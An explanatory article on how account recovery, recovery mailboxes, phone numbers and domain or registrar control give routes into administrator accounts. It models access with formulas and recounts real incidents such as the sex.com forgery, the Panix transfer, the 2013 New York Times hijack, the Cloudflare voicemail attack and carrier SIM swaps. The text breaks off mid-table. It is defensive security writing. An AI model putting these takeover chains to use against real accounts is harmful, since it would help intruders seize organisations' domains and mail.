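# Account recovery, email and domain control as routes to administrator accounts

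## How account recovery works and why it leads back to a domain

Account recovery is the procedure by which an online service lets people back into an account after they have lost their password, phone or hardware key. The service emails a link, texts a code or has a support agent ask some questions, and whoever passes the check can set a new password. Recovery is therefore a second way to sign in, and an intruder can choose whichever way is easier, so an account is only as safe as its weakest way in. *When the Password Doesn't Work*, an overview of fallback sign-in for websites, explains that if the fallback check lets impostors through more easily than the password does, the fallback sets the account's level of security.

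The US standards agency NIST sorts account recovery methods into four classes in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The user can keep a saved code, usually on paper. The service can send a new code to an email, phone or postal address. A trusted associate can receive the code. Or the user can prove their identity again. All of these methods rely on something outside the account. A *recovery anchor* is anything that lets whoever controls it regain or reset an account, such as a recovery mailbox, a phone number, a domain, a login at the company that manages the domain, or a support desk.

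Account recovery relies most often on the user's email inbox, and access to the inbox is often enough alone. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, opened accounts on 71 websites and switched on multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to sign in, such as a code or a hardware key. A week later they posed as a user who had lost the second factor and any backup codes. They regained 37 of the 71 accounts, and for 26 of those 37, access to the email inbox was sufficient. They could not recover 30 accounts, and the other four services never answered. These were new accounts on free plans, so the proportions may not carry over to a company with a paid contract. The study is still relevant to administrators because two services aimed at businesses asked the account's owner to approve the reset. The researchers were the only user, so the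 request went to the same inbox and they approved it themselves.

### The accounts with nobody above them

Employees usually sign in through an *identity provider*, a service that confirms who they are to their company's other systems. Someone who gets into an employee's account there can also get into the mail, code and payroll systems that the account opens. A *super-administrator* is an account that can change every other account and setting in an identity or email system. It can, for example, reset passwords, remove hardware keys and create other administrators. In cloud computing, the *root user* is the original owner identity of a cloud account and has powers that ordinary administrators lack. An AI developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider depends on such an identity, like any other customer.

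Removing an intruder from the identity provider doesn't log them out of the systems that rely on it. NIST notes that the provider and those systems manage their sessions separately.

An employee who loses a hardware key can ask an administrator for help, but a top administrator who loses one has nobody inside the company to ask. The provider then needs outside evidence that this person speaks for the customer, and for a business the obvious evidence is control of the company's domain name. Google, for instance, lets a locked-out customer of its Workspace office suite start a password recovery by adding a particular record to the domain's settings.

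### Who controls a domain

A domain name such as example.com involves several parties. The *registrant* is the person or organisation that holds the name, and the *registrar* is the company that sells and manages it. The DNS is the public directory that lists which servers handle a domain's website and mail. A *nameserver* gives the authoritative DNS answers for a domain, and the *DNS host* is the company that runs the nameservers. The *registry* operates a whole ending, such as .com or .ai, and keeps the list of which nameservers belong to which domain.

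A domain's registrar and DNS host are often the same firm, but they can be different. *A Registrant's Guide to Protecting Domain Name Registration Accounts* (2010), by the security committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, treats registration and DNS hosting as distinct operations; some organisations run their own nameservers, while others use the registrar's or hire a third party. A company can therefore have two separate logins, either of which can be used to redirect its mail. Someone with the DNS host login can change the nameservers' answers, while someone with the registrar login can change which nameservers the domain uses and so override the DNS host entirely.

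Most domains list administrative, technical and billing contacts in addition to the registrant. ICANN warned in 2010 that at most registrars these contacts could make certain changes to the registration, including to its nameservers.

Four kinds of DNS record matter for account recovery.

| Record | What it contains | What somebody gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| NS | The names of the domain's nameservers | Control of every other answer, mail included |
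| MX | The servers that accept mail for the domain | New mail goes to a server of their choice |
| CNAME | An alias that points one name at another | Redirection of a subdomain, or proof of control to a provider |
| TXT | Free text | Proof of control to a provider |

To check that a customer controls a domain, the provider gives them a random string to publish in the domain's DNS, which only someone who can edit the DNS can do. This shows that the person can edit the records today, but not that they should be able to, so a thief who has gained that access passes as easily as the owner.

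### The path of a reset link

A provider that never asks for this kind of proof can still rely on the domain because of how email is routed. Suppose an administrator's recovery address is admin@example.com.

1. Somebody enters the administrator's username and clicks "forgot password". The service looks up the recovery address, generates a random one-time token and writes an email with a link that contains it.
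2. The service's mail server has to find out where mail for example.com goes, so it queries the DNS. The registry for .com supplies the NS records, and one of the nameservers on that list supplies the MX record.
3. The mail server connects to whichever machine the MX record names and hands over the message.
4. Whoever can read mail on that machine follows the link. The token matches, and the service offers a form for a new password.

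A sending server looks up the domain's MX record to find where to deliver mail, and it doesn't ordinarily check whether that record has changed since last week. Anyone who can edit the record, or change the NS records so that other nameservers answer, can therefore choose which machine receives the recovery link. A strong password and a hardware key on the mailbox don't prevent this, because the message never reaches the mailbox. NIST limits emailed recovery codes to 24 hours, but a short expiry time doesn't help much because an intruder who has already changed the DNS can request a new code.

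An attacker who takes control of a domain receives its new mail, which is enough to get a reset link, but not the old messages, which stay on the old server. DNS changes also take time to spread, up to 72 hours for a new record by Google's estimate, though usually far less. Registry lock protects a domain by making the registry hold changes until a separate manual check confirms them. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS answers so that the receiver can reject forged ones, but it is little use against somebody with the registrar login, who can often replace or remove the signing information too. Control of the DNS can also let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for the website.

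SEAL (2025), a security group that helps projects after domain thefts, reported that it had assisted numerous victims over the previous year and that the attacks all followed the same pattern. The attacker took the domain at the registrar and could then change the MX records, collect the mail and reset the passwords of most accounts registered to addresses on the domain. Two-factor sign-in protected some accounts but not others. SEAL gives no counts, so how often it worked is unknown, but the toy example below shows why this would vary.

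### Access as a formula

In 2019 Sven Hammann, Saša Radomirović, Ralf Sasse and David Basin introduced the *account access graph*, which records these connections precisely enough for a computer to search them. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a graph with a vertex for each account, device and credential. A coloured arrow runs from one vertex to another if the first helps give access to the second. Getting into an account requires everything linked to it by arrows of one colour (an AND), and any of the colours will do (an OR).

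An *access set* for an account is a minimal set of vertices that is enough to get in, directly or through a chain of other accounts. If any member is removed, the rest are no longer enough. The 2022 study drew such graphs for private individuals, but Radomirović's *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* extends the idea to organisations' accounts.

Take a single administrator account with three ways in:

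Admin = (password AND hardware key) OR (recovery mailbox AND phone) OR domain control

Two more lines fill in what the last two routes rest on. The recovery mailbox lies on the company's own domain, so there are two ways to receive its mail:

Recovery mailbox = mailbox login OR domain control

Domain control = registrar login OR registrar support

"Registrar support" means an agent at the registrar who hands the domain over because of deception, bribery or a mistake. MITRE's *Compromise Infrastructure* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers both branches. An attacker can get into the listed owner's email and claim to have forgotten the password, or can manipulate the registrar's help desk. MITRE adds that preventive controls cannot easily stop these attacks, because they happen outside the company's own defences.

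Now substitute the lower lines into the first. One of the combinations that comes out is domain control plus phone, which is redundant, since domain control already suffices without the phone. Strike it and four minimal sets remain:

- password and hardware key
- mailbox login and phone
- registrar login
- registrar support

Two of the four sets have a single member, and neither is part of the administrator's usual sign-in. A longer password and a better hardware key would leave three of the four sets unchanged. In Hammann and colleagues' terms, the account has a *backdoor* with respect to an attacker whose only skill is persuading registrar staff, because that attacker can get in through recovery but not through the primary sign-in.

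The account would be somewhat safer if the provider stopped accepting proof of domain control. Control of the domain would still give an attacker the mailbox, so the sets sufficient to get into the account would be password and key; mailbox login and phone; registrar login and phone; and registrar support and phone. Someone who stole the domain would also need the phone number, so the added protection depends on how hard it is to take over a phone number.

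The bigger change comes from a different rule, under which recovery resets only the password and the service still demands the hardware key afterwards:

Admin = hardware key AND (password OR (recovery mailbox AND phone) OR domain control)

Expand it in the same way:

- hardware key and password
- hardware key, mailbox login and phone
- hardware key and registrar login
- hardware key and registrar support

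There are still four sets, but every one now includes the key. Someone who steals the domain from another continent can get a new password but must then present a physical object that is in the administrator's pocket, so stealing the domain is no longer enough to get in. The key blocks this attack only under the new rule. Under the original rule, only one of the four sets included the key, so an attacker could avoid it by using another. The company still has to deal with the stolen domain, and any colleague's account without a key is as exposed as before.

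### What the key costs

The drawback is that owners can be locked out of their accounts. In *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, Büttner and Gruschka (2024) score this risk for access methods such as phones and memorised passwords. They identify the minimal sets of methods that give access to an account and assign each method the value 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of sets it appears in. Each set's score is the lowest value among its members. The sum of these scores is a lower bound on how many methods the owner must lose before losing the account.

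| Recovery rule | Smallest set that gets an intruder in | Lockout score |
|---|---|---|
| Any recovery route opens the account | 1 | 4 |
| Same, but the provider refuses proof of domain control | 2 | 2 |
| Recovery resets the password, key still required | 2 | 1 |
| Same, with a spare key registered | 2 | 2 |

For the original account, every item appears once, so each of the four sets scores 1 and the total is 4. If the key is compulsory, it appears in all four sets, so each set scores a quarter, the total is 1, and losing the key means losing the account. A spare key is cheap and brings the score back to 2 without helping a remote attacker, and NIST tells services to encourage users to keep at least two separate means of signing in. Providers still have reason to prefer the forgiving rule, because customers who lock themselves out complain at once, whereas nobody notices a backdoor until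 someone uses it.

Büttner and Gruschka also rated security on a three-step scale, where an AND takes the rating of its strongest part and an OR takes that of its weakest. If the registrar login has only a password, the toy account rates low under the original rule and high once the key is compulsory. They surveyed 94 Google users in January 2023, of whom 76 had a recovery email address and two used a security key. No account rated high, and most rated low. The researchers could not inspect the recovery mailboxes and assigned all of them the lowest rating, so the low ratings partly reflect that assumption. Even so, a Google account that could be recovered through a mailbox was no more secure than that mailbox.

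NIST's rule for ordinary two-factor accounts is almost as strict as the compulsory key. The service must obtain two recovery codes by different methods, one code plus a sign-in with an authenticator the user still has, or a repeat of the identity check. The toy account's middle route does not meet this standard, because codes sent to a mailbox and a phone are both issued codes and count as one method. Proof of domain control is not one of the options.

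The formula oversimplifies by treating each route as open or shut, because some services adjust their checks to the circumstances. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) showed through experiments that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn step up their checks when a recovery attempt looks suspicious. Google asked for background knowledge or a second factor that the user had set up earlier. Amazon and LinkedIn showed a CAPTCHA, which stops bulk automated attacks but would hardly slow a person targeting one particular administrator account.

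A formula also describes access at only one moment. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) adds changes over time, as users or adversaries add and remove credentials. This matters for an administrator account because an intruder with ten minutes of access can enrol a new key and delete the owner's. SEAL warns that a team that regains its domain must still look for administrator accounts the attacker left behind.

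The toy example also omits the branch where a separate firm hosts the DNS. A login at that firm can change the MX record too, so under the original rule that login alone is also enough.

### The registrar account that depends on its own domain

A registrar account, like any other account, has a recovery procedure. *Protecting against unauthorized domain transfers*, a help page from the registrar Name.com, says that without two-factor sign-in, a registrar account is only as secure as the email address attached to it, because the password reset goes to that address.

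Suppose that address is admin@example.com, and example.com is the domain the account manages. The registrar login now depends on the mailbox, the mailbox depends on the domain, and the domain depends on the registrar login. Put that into the original formula, with no second factor at the registrar:

Registrar login = registrar password OR recovery mailbox

The mailbox login becomes sufficient by itself. Whoever has it resets the registrar password, takes the domain, and proves domain control to the provider. The set "mailbox login and phone" drops out, since the phone no longer adds anything, and the minimal sets are now password and key, mailbox login, registrar password, registrar support. Three of the four have one member. A company that carefully demanded a phone code alongside the recovery email has lost the benefit through a setting at a different firm, one that its identity team may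 never have looked at. (With the hardware key compulsory, the mailbox thief would still need the key.)

The same loop can occur with a cloud provider. If a company hosts its domain's DNS in a cloud account, and the root user's recovery address is on that domain, an ordinary administrator with permission to edit DNS records can reroute the root user's mail. That administrator can then take over the root account if an email is enough to reset its password and no second factor is required.

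Once a thief has changed a domain's DNS settings, the rightful owner cannot use email to recover accounts tied to that domain, because the reset messages go to the thief. The registrar's warnings go to the thief too, and ICANN described attackers who altered DNS settings specifically to stop those warnings from reaching the owner. NIST guards against a version of this problem by requiring the service to also send notice of the recovery by post if the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code.

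The usual advice is to break the loop by putting the registrar account's email somewhere else. SEAL recommends a separate address to avoid "recursive dependencies". ICANN suggested contact addresses on another domain, in another account and possibly at another registrar. In one of its examples, example.com and example.net are in separate registrar accounts, each with contact addresses on the other domain. This keeps a thief who takes the first account from immediately silencing the warnings about it, as intended. But the thief now receives all mail for example.com. If the contact address also receives password resets, that mail includes the reset link for the account that manages example.net. The thief can then take the second domain too, so the owner gains only a little time.

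People also create such loops in their personal accounts. Hammann and colleagues found loops in the accounts of seven of their twenty participants. In three of those loops, two email accounts were each other's recovery address.

Name.com's *Protecting against unauthorized domain transfers* recommends using a Gmail address instead of one on the customer's own domain. This removes the circular dependency, but the company's domain and every account that relies on it then depend on a consumer mailbox that the company does not administer and whose recovery phone number probably belongs to one employee.

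## Domain theft through registrars, 1995 to 2013

In the toy example, registrar support was the only route that required no password, phone or key. Thieves were using it by 1995. In 1994, the entrepreneur Gary Kremen registered sex.com for free by emailing Network Solutions, then the only registrar for .com. He listed his business, Online Classifieds, as the registrant and himself as the contact.

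*Kremen v. Cohen*, a 2003 opinion of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, describes how Gary Kremen lost the domain sex.com, which he had registered to his business, Online Classifieds. Stephen Cohen, a con man who had been imprisoned for impersonating a bankruptcy lawyer, sent Network Solutions a letter that he claimed to have received from Online Classifieds. In it, the company's supposed president wrote that the company had dismissed Kremen, had not yet replaced him as administrative contact, and now wanted to give the domain to Cohen. She explained that she was writing through Cohen because the company had no direct internet connection. Cohen had signed the letter with the name of Kremen's housemate, which he misspelled. Network Solutions transferred the domain without contacting Kremen. When he complained, the company told him it was too late to undo the transfer.

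The letter was a poor forgery, but the story about the dismissal was well chosen, because a registrar has a reason not to ask a registered contact who has left on bad terms. Companies do lose the employee who looked after their domain and write to the registrar about it. Network Solutions could hardly have rejected every such letter, but it could have emailed Kremen.

A federal district court found that the letter was a forgery, ordered the return of the domain, and awarded Kremen $40 million in compensation and $25 million in punitive damages. Cohen moved his money offshore and disappeared. Kremen put up a "wanted" poster on sex.com with a $50,000 reward and also sued Network Solutions.

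The appeals court rejected his contract claims, partly because he had paid nothing for the name, but allowed his claim for *conversion*, the civil wrong of disposing of someone else's property. The lower court had ruled that conversion did not cover anything as intangible as a domain. Kozinski disagreed, reasoning that a domain is well defined, that only its registrant controls it, and that registering one is like staking a claim to land at the title office. If California law still required a connection to some document, the DNS would satisfy that requirement. Samson, in *Gary Kremen, et al. v. Stephen Michael Cohen, et al*, quotes the passage in which the court compared Network Solutions to a corporation that gives away someone's shares because of a forged letter. The ruling meant that the registrar could be liable even if it had not been negligent, but did not decide whether it was liable.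 Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions some years after the theft, settled in 2004.

CircleID's *Sex.com Settles Monumental Case Against VeriSign/Network Solutions* reported the settlement and a new claim, apparently from Kremen's side, that Cohen had got the domain immediately just by phoning and asking for it. The report gives no evidence for this, and the courts had relied on the letter. In both versions, Network Solutions did not check with the owner.

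### The Panix transfer

By 2005 .com had many competing registrars, and customers could move a domain from one to another. ICANN's rules required the new registrar to get explicit approval from the registrant or the administrative contact. The transfer then went through unless the old registrar objected within five days.

That January somebody with stolen credit card details used this procedure to take panix.com, the domain of a New York internet provider. The order went through Fibranet, a British *reseller*, meaning a firm that sells a registrar's services to its own customers. The registrar was Melbourne IT in Australia. It had delegated the job of getting approval to Fibranet, and according to ICANN's *Domain Name Hijacking* (2005), a report by its security committee, Fibranet never emailed Panix's administrative contact. Cole, in *Email from Tim Cole to Bruce Tonkin*, reconstructed the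 dates for ICANN from both registrars' records:

- 8 January: Melbourne IT asks the registry, Verisign, to transfer the domain.
- 9 January: Verisign notifies Dotster, Panix's registrar, which takes no action.
- 14 January: The transfer completes automatically.
- 15 January: At about 1 a.m. on a Saturday in New York, the nameservers change and Panix notices.
- 16 January: Late on Sunday afternoon, Melbourne IT puts the old nameservers back.

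Panix spent much of the intervening 40 hours looking for someone with the authority to help. Its staff could not reach either registrar on the numbers they could find. They appealed to a mailing list for network engineers and eventually reached a senior Melbourne IT employee on his mobile phone. Melbourne IT's round-the-clock support was for its own customers, and Panix was not one of them.

The Register (2005) reported that thousands of Panix customers lost email access and that many messages never turned up. Some of the mail had gone to Fibranet's default mail server. Fibranet suspected card fraud and froze the domain, which kept the thief from redirecting it again. Panix found no evidence that anyone had misused the mail, but it told subscribers to treat anything sensitive as compromised.

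*Guarding Against Domain Name Hijacking* (Koonce, 2005) reported that week that Panix's spokespeople said the domain had been locked, but the registry's records showed otherwise. Matt Larson of Verisign wrote on the engineers' list (NANOG, 2005) that panix.com had no registrar lock at the time of the transfer. Cole concluded the same, and added that the registry's software would have automatically rejected the request if a lock had been in place. *Was panix.com in registrar-lock?* (Johnson, 2005), posted to the same list, passed on a report that Panix had not signed up for Dotster's locking service. Johnson's own registrar had locked all his domains and told him afterwards. Because defaults differed so much between registrars, it was easy to believe wrongly that a domain was locked.

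### What the committee found

The Panix thief did not need to get into anyone's account. ICANN's committee also described two thefts in which the thief used account recovery to get into an account at the registrar.

In April 2005 a caller persuaded a fairly new support agent at Network Solutions to change the administrative contact email for Hushmail, a secure email service. He then requested a password reset, received it at his own address, and redirected Hushmail's website to a defaced page. Hushmail's chief technology officer regained access by resetting the password again through the billing contact, which the intruder had not changed.

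The administrative contact for commercials.com had an address on a different domain, blinktv.net. A thief waited for blinktv.net to expire, registered it legally, and set it up to receive all mail sent there. The thief then received the registrar's reset link for commercials.com. The owner had, in effect, followed the advice to keep the contact address on a separate domain, but lost commercials.com by letting that separate domain expire.

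The committee made ten recommendations. It said that registries and registrars should implement transfer locks and authorisation codes properly, and that registrars should tell customers about the lock. Registrars should also publish emergency contacts and agree on what an owner must show to get a stolen domain restored quickly. The committee asked them to investigate whether the old registrar should have to warn the owner of a transfer, since a warning might have prevented the theft of Panix's domain. It also said ICANN should consider making identity checks by email as strict as checks by post or in person. ICANN's staff had pointed out in April that approval sent from the right email address could still come from a thief.

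Many of the recommendations are to investigate or consider something. Elsewhere in the report, the committee raised a stronger idea, similar to Kozinski's reasoning, of putting the financial and legal risk of a fraudulent transfer on the registrar closest to the wrongdoer. In its recommendations, it went no further than asking ICANN to look into tougher enforcement. Alexis Rosen, Panix's president, argued in E-Commerce Times that the recommendations would do little to deter thieves, and he called for heavier penalties on registrars. According to its record of the *SSAC Domain Hijacking Report* (2005), ICANN's board forwarded the report to interested parties and encouraged them to develop best practices.

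### What each lock stops

Suppose a thief who knows only the public details of example.com asks another registrar to take it over.

1. The new registrar needs the domain's *authorisation code*, a password for that one domain. The current registrar must give it to the registrant on request. Without the code, the transfer cannot start.
2. If the current registrar has set a *transfer lock*, the registry rejects the request even if the code is right. Only the current registrar can remove this lock, often at a click from the customer's account.
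3. If neither stops the request, the five-day wait begins, and the owner depends on the current registrar to notice.

Either of the first two would have stopped the Panix thief, who had no access at Dotster, but .com did not yet use authorisation codes. Some registrars also weakened the codes by using the same one for every domain they managed.

Neither the lock nor the code helps much against somebody who is already inside the registrar account. That person can switch off the lock and ask for the code, or leave the domain where it is and change its nameservers. A registrar can set a second lock against updates, but it can also remove that lock. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* explains that, in a domain's public record, statuses beginning with "client" come from the registrar, while those beginning with "server" come from the registry and take precedence.

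Registry lock uses the "server" statuses. In *Registry Lock Service* (2009), Verisign asked ICANN for permission to sell it for .com and .net after a trial that began in late 2008. The sample price was $100 per domain a year for small orders. To lift the lock, an authorised person at the registrar submits a request, and Verisign phones that person to ask for a security phrase before unlocking the domain. Melbourne IT's *Registry lock services* adds a customer passphrase and relocks the domain after 48 hours.

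| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Who can lift or supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation code | A transfer by someone without the code | Any change at the current registrar | The registrar, for whoever passes as the registrant |
| Transfer lock | A transfer to another registrar | A change of nameservers at the current registrar | The registrar, often through the customer's account |
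| Registry lock | Transfers, deletion and new nameservers, even if the registrar requests them | Changes to mail records at the DNS host | The registry, after a manual check with the registrar |

With registry lock, a stolen registrar password is no longer enough to move a domain or change its nameservers. But Verisign phones an employee of the registrar rather than the domain's owner, so it still relies on the registrar to tell customers from impostors. Network Solutions failed to do this in 1995, and impostors were still deceiving registrar staff in the 2020s.

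### The New York Times and a reseller's login

On 27 August 2013, visitors to nytimes.com began reaching a server that the newspaper did not control. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. The attackers had used a phishing email to steal a login from a reseller of Melbourne IT, the newspaper's registrar, and then used that login to change the domain's nameservers. Melbourne IT sent the change to the registry as it would any other update.

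Cloudflare, which helped with the clean-up, wrote in *Details Behind Today's Internet Hacks* (2013) that Melbourne IT had a reputation for better security than most registrars, but the registrar seemed unable at first to correct the records. Verisign rolled them back and put a registry lock on the domain, though some internet providers' servers had stored the false records and would keep using them for up to a day. The site was down for six hours, according to National Geographic's *Gone Phishing* (2013).

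The attack involved five domains at three organisations, and one of the five had registry lock, according to Melbourne IT's technology chief, Bruce Tonkin, in iTnews' *Melbourne IT reseller creds pinched in phishing attack*. The attackers could not change the locked domain's nameservers, but they did change its administrative contact. The domain was probably twitter.com, which Cloudflare found locked and still working. The newspaper's own story, carried by NDTV, reported that a public lookup listed the Syrian Electronic Army in Twitter's contact details. Melbourne IT was therefore nearly right when it told customers that some of the targeted domains had registry lock and "were thus not affected", a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Syrian Electronic Army Strikes Again In 'Modern-Day Defacement'* (2013).

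The evidence that the lock worked therefore comes from a single domain, but it is good evidence, because the attackers plainly had access to the record and tried to alter it. Verisign later reported that another series of hijackings, probably carried out with stolen registrar credentials, had hit domains that had no lock. The contact details were most likely open to alteration because .com registrars kept them in their own databases, outside the registry's control. The change to Twitter's record looked like vandalism, but at Hushmail a change to the administrative contact had been the first step towards a password reset.

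Registry lock had existed for several years by then, but it complicated automatic renewals, and many large companies had not adopted it. HD Moore, a security researcher at Rapid7, found that starbucks.com, techcrunch.com and several other domains gained it within 16 hours of the attack. At the time of Dark Reading's report, ibm.com, adobe.com and the security firms' domains symantec.com and mcafee.com still did not have it.

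### A lost website

A New York Times spokeswoman said the attackers "never had access to our site", according to iMediaEthics' *NYTimes Attacked by Syrian Electronic Army, 'A Big Deal,' Times CIO Says*. Moore called the episode "more of a modern-day defacement than a real intrusion". The common view in 2013 was that the victim of domain theft lost a website for some hours, or a valuable name for good, but that the theft did not affect the company's internal systems.

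Specialists knew that whoever controlled a domain could also take its email. ICANN's committee warned in 2005 that an attacker could route an organisation's email through their own system and read it undetected for an extended period. Moore told Dark Reading that the newspaper's incoming mail could have been stolen, and that a thief could have used such mail to obtain certificates in a victim's name, though he saw no sign that these attackers had tried. Poynter (2013) reported that David Ulevitch of the DNS company OpenDNS was worried about reporters' confidential sources.

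They were mostly concerned with what people wrote to each other. Thieves had already used reset links to get into registrar accounts and take domains, but hardly anyone discussed how a thief could take a domain first and then use its mail to reset the company's other accounts. On the day of the attack, the newspaper's chief information officer advised employees to "be careful when sending email communications", but this would not have stopped anyone from requesting a password reset.

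## Personal mailboxes and phone numbers that reset company accounts, 2012 to 2024

On 1 June 2012, fourteen months before the attack on nytimes.com, an attacker used a series of password resets to send visitors of the message board 4chan to the Twitter page of a hacker group called UGNazi. 4chan was a customer of Cloudflare, then a startup, which runs its customers' nameservers so that it can speed up their sites and filter out attacks. The attacker got in through the voicemail of Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, but Cloudflare found no sign that they had entered its core systems.

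### From a voicemail box to a customer's DNS

Cloudflare published its findings the same day and revised them as it learned more. The first explanation in Cloudflare's *Post Mortem* (2012) was that the attacker had spent weeks getting Google's recovery system to add a fraudulent recovery address to Prince's personal Gmail account. By 4 June the company had replaced this explanation, because it and Google had traced the break-in to Prince's phone line. Prince, in *The Four Critical Security Flaws that Resulted in Last Friday's Hack*, gave the final version, and AT&T's call logs later supplied the details of the first step:

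1. On the morning of 1 June, somebody phoned AT&T's customer support and claimed to be Prince. The caller could not answer the account's security question, but the agent accepted the last four digits of Prince's social security number and redirected his voicemail to an outside number.
2. The attacker asked Google to reset the password of Prince's personal Gmail account and to deliver the code in an automated phone call. Prince did not recognise the number and let it ring, so Google's system left the code in the fraudulent voicemail box.
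3. The attacker used the code to take over the Gmail account, which was also the recovery address for Prince's company account. Cloudflare's email ran on Google Apps, the business suite now called Workspace. The attacker requested a reset there too and picked up the message in Gmail.
4. The company account had two-factor sign-in, but a flaw in Google's recovery process switched it off. Prince was an administrator, so the attacker could now open the administration panel for the whole company's email.
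5. The attacker requested a password reset for 4chan's Cloudflare account. Cloudflare sent blind copies of these emails to some of its administrators, so the attacker could read the reset message in a Cloudflare mailbox, log in as 4chan and change its DNS.

The attack took less than two hours. The attacker was in Prince's Gmail account for about 1 hour 35 minutes and in Cloudflare's email for about 28 minutes. The attacker probably lost access at times, because the company's staff kept resetting passwords and ending sessions.

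Within two minutes of the automated call at 11:39 a.m., Prince had a notice that his Gmail password had changed. He reset it, the attacker reset it again, and the account changed hands 10 times in 15 minutes, he told the security news site Krebs on Security. Claburn (2012) reports in *Google Apps Security Beat By CloudFlare Hackers* that this ended when the attacker removed Prince's phone number and email address from the recovery settings. Prince later suggested that Google restrict such removals just after a password reset. He learned about the voicemail only that evening, when a friend told him it sounded strange.

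### Why the password and the second factor did not help

Prince's Gmail password had more than 20 random characters and his voicemail PIN had 24 digits, but their length didn't help, because a reset replaces the old password and the AT&T agent redirected the voicemail without needing the PIN. The company account, unlike the Gmail account, had a second factor, which should have stopped the attacker at step 4. Google told Krebs on Security that recovering an administrator account through its secondary email address also disabled two-factor sign-in.

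In the notation of the toy example, Cloudflare thought it had this rule:

Company account = second factor AND (password OR personal Gmail)

Because of the flaw, it actually had this one:

Company account = (password AND second factor) OR personal Gmail

Two more lines fill in what the Gmail account rested on:

Personal Gmail = Gmail password OR voicemail

Voicemail = voicemail PIN OR AT&T support

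Substituting the lower lines into the second rule shows that AT&T support was sufficient by itself. One support agent at the phone company could mistakenly hand over control of email administration at a firm that ran DNS for other firms.

Prince had given his Gmail address when Cloudflare first set up its email, much as Name.com recommends for registrar accounts. A review of Cloudflare's email administrators would have listed Prince, who was entitled to that access, but it would not normally have covered his Gmail account or the voicemail box that could be used to reset it.

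Google had blocked the flaw by the next day. It also advised companies with several administrators to turn off resets through secondary addresses and have administrators reset one another's accounts, as SecurityWeek's *Google Two-Factor Authentication Flaw Exposed Google Apps Customers* reported. By 7 June it appeared to have stopped offering Gmail account recovery by phone call.

Cloudflare stopped copying reset emails to administrators. It also replaced every customer's API keys, which let software make changes to a customer's account, because it had found some of them in the compromised mailboxes. Prince removed his personal email address from anything to do with the company, took his phone numbers off his Google accounts and switched to codes generated by an app. He also put a passcode on the AT&T account, an option that many AT&T agents did not seem to know about. AT&T assured him that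 nobody could redirect text messages the way the attacker had redirected his voicemail.

### Two stolen usernames

Two months later, attackers who wanted the Twitter username @mat took over most of the online accounts of its owner, the Wired journalist Mat Honan. Honan agreed not to press charges, and in return one of the attackers helped him reconstruct the attack for *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (Honan, 2012).

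Honan's Twitter profile linked to his website, which gave his Gmail address. Google's recovery page showed a partly hidden version of his backup address, which was easy to guess and belonged to Apple's email service. Apple's phone support would issue a temporary password to a caller who knew the customer's billing address and the last four digits of a payment card. The billing address was in the public registration record of Honan's domain. To get the card digits, the attackers called Amazon and added a detail to his account, then called again and used that detail to get into the account, where the digits were visible.

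The attackers called Apple at 4:33 p.m. By 4:54 they had changed Honan's Gmail password, and at 5:02 they reset his Twitter password. Between 5:00 and 5:05 they also erased his phone, tablet and laptop to stop him from getting back in, which destroyed his only copies of more than a year of family photographs. They announced the hack on his Twitter account at 5:12.

The Cloudflare attack had depended on a bug at Google and on an AT&T agent who apparently departed from policy, but in Honan's case the procedures seem to have worked more or less as intended. Apple said its staff had not completely followed its internal policies, but an Apple support agent had told Honan that these details were all Apple needed, and Wired got into another account the same way the following Monday. Amazon showed the last four digits because they are of little use for buying anything, while Apple accepted them as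 proof of identity. Neither company would have found the problem by examining only its own procedures. Both companies then tightened their procedures, according to Silicon Republic's *Amazon and Apple make security changes following hack attack on Wired reporter*. Honan thought two-factor sign-in on his Gmail account might have prevented the whole attack, partly because Google would then not have shown the backup address.

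In January 2014 a thief targeted another Twitter username, @N, for which its owner, Naoki Hiroshima, had once refused $50,000. Hiroshima's email used his own domain, registered with GoDaddy, as he explained in an account that the security blog Darknet reproduced. The thief got card digits from PayPal, and GoDaddy accepted them as proof of identity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hacked off* (2014). In a statement printed in OnlineDomain's *GoDaddy’s Statement Regarding the @N PayPal/GoDaddy Issue* (2014), GoDaddy admitted that the caller had deceived one of its employees but added that he already had much of the information he needed. PayPal denied any fault, as TheDomains' *Go Daddy Owns it Role in the Twitter @N Case* (2014) reported.

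After taking over the GoDaddy account, the thief changed the domain's MX record and asked Twitter for password resets. The new MX record took time to spread, so the reset emails did not reach the thief, and Hiroshima meanwhile changed the email address on his Twitter account, Silicon UK reported. But the thief still controlled the domains and used them to extort the username from Hiroshima, who wanted the domains back more than he wanted to keep @N.

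### Taking the phone number itself

AT&T's assurance about text messages did not cover a simpler attack, taking over the whole phone number. A SIM card is a chip that identifies a subscriber to the mobile network, and the carrier's records link each number to one card. Customers lose phones and damage cards, so every carrier has a procedure for linking an existing number to a new SIM, which is in effect account recovery for the phone number. In a *SIM swap*, someone posing as the customer gets the carrier to link the number to a card in another phone. The victim's phone loses service, and the impostor receives the calls and texts, including reset codes. In a *port-out*, the impostor moves the number to a different carrier instead.

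Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how hard it is to take over a phone number at five US carriers in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020). They made up 10 identities and opened a prepaid account for each at every carrier, 50 accounts in all. They used each phone for at least a week to build a history. Then, between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and asked to move the number to a new SIM card, saying the old one seemed faulty.

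The assistants played a weak attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number and could do little beyond topping up the account or luring the customer into calling a particular number. When they could not answer a question, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer. They followed a script and did not try to charm or pressure anyone, yet they got 39 of the 50 numbers.

| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | What the agents accepted |
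|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Details of the last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), details of the last payment (1) |
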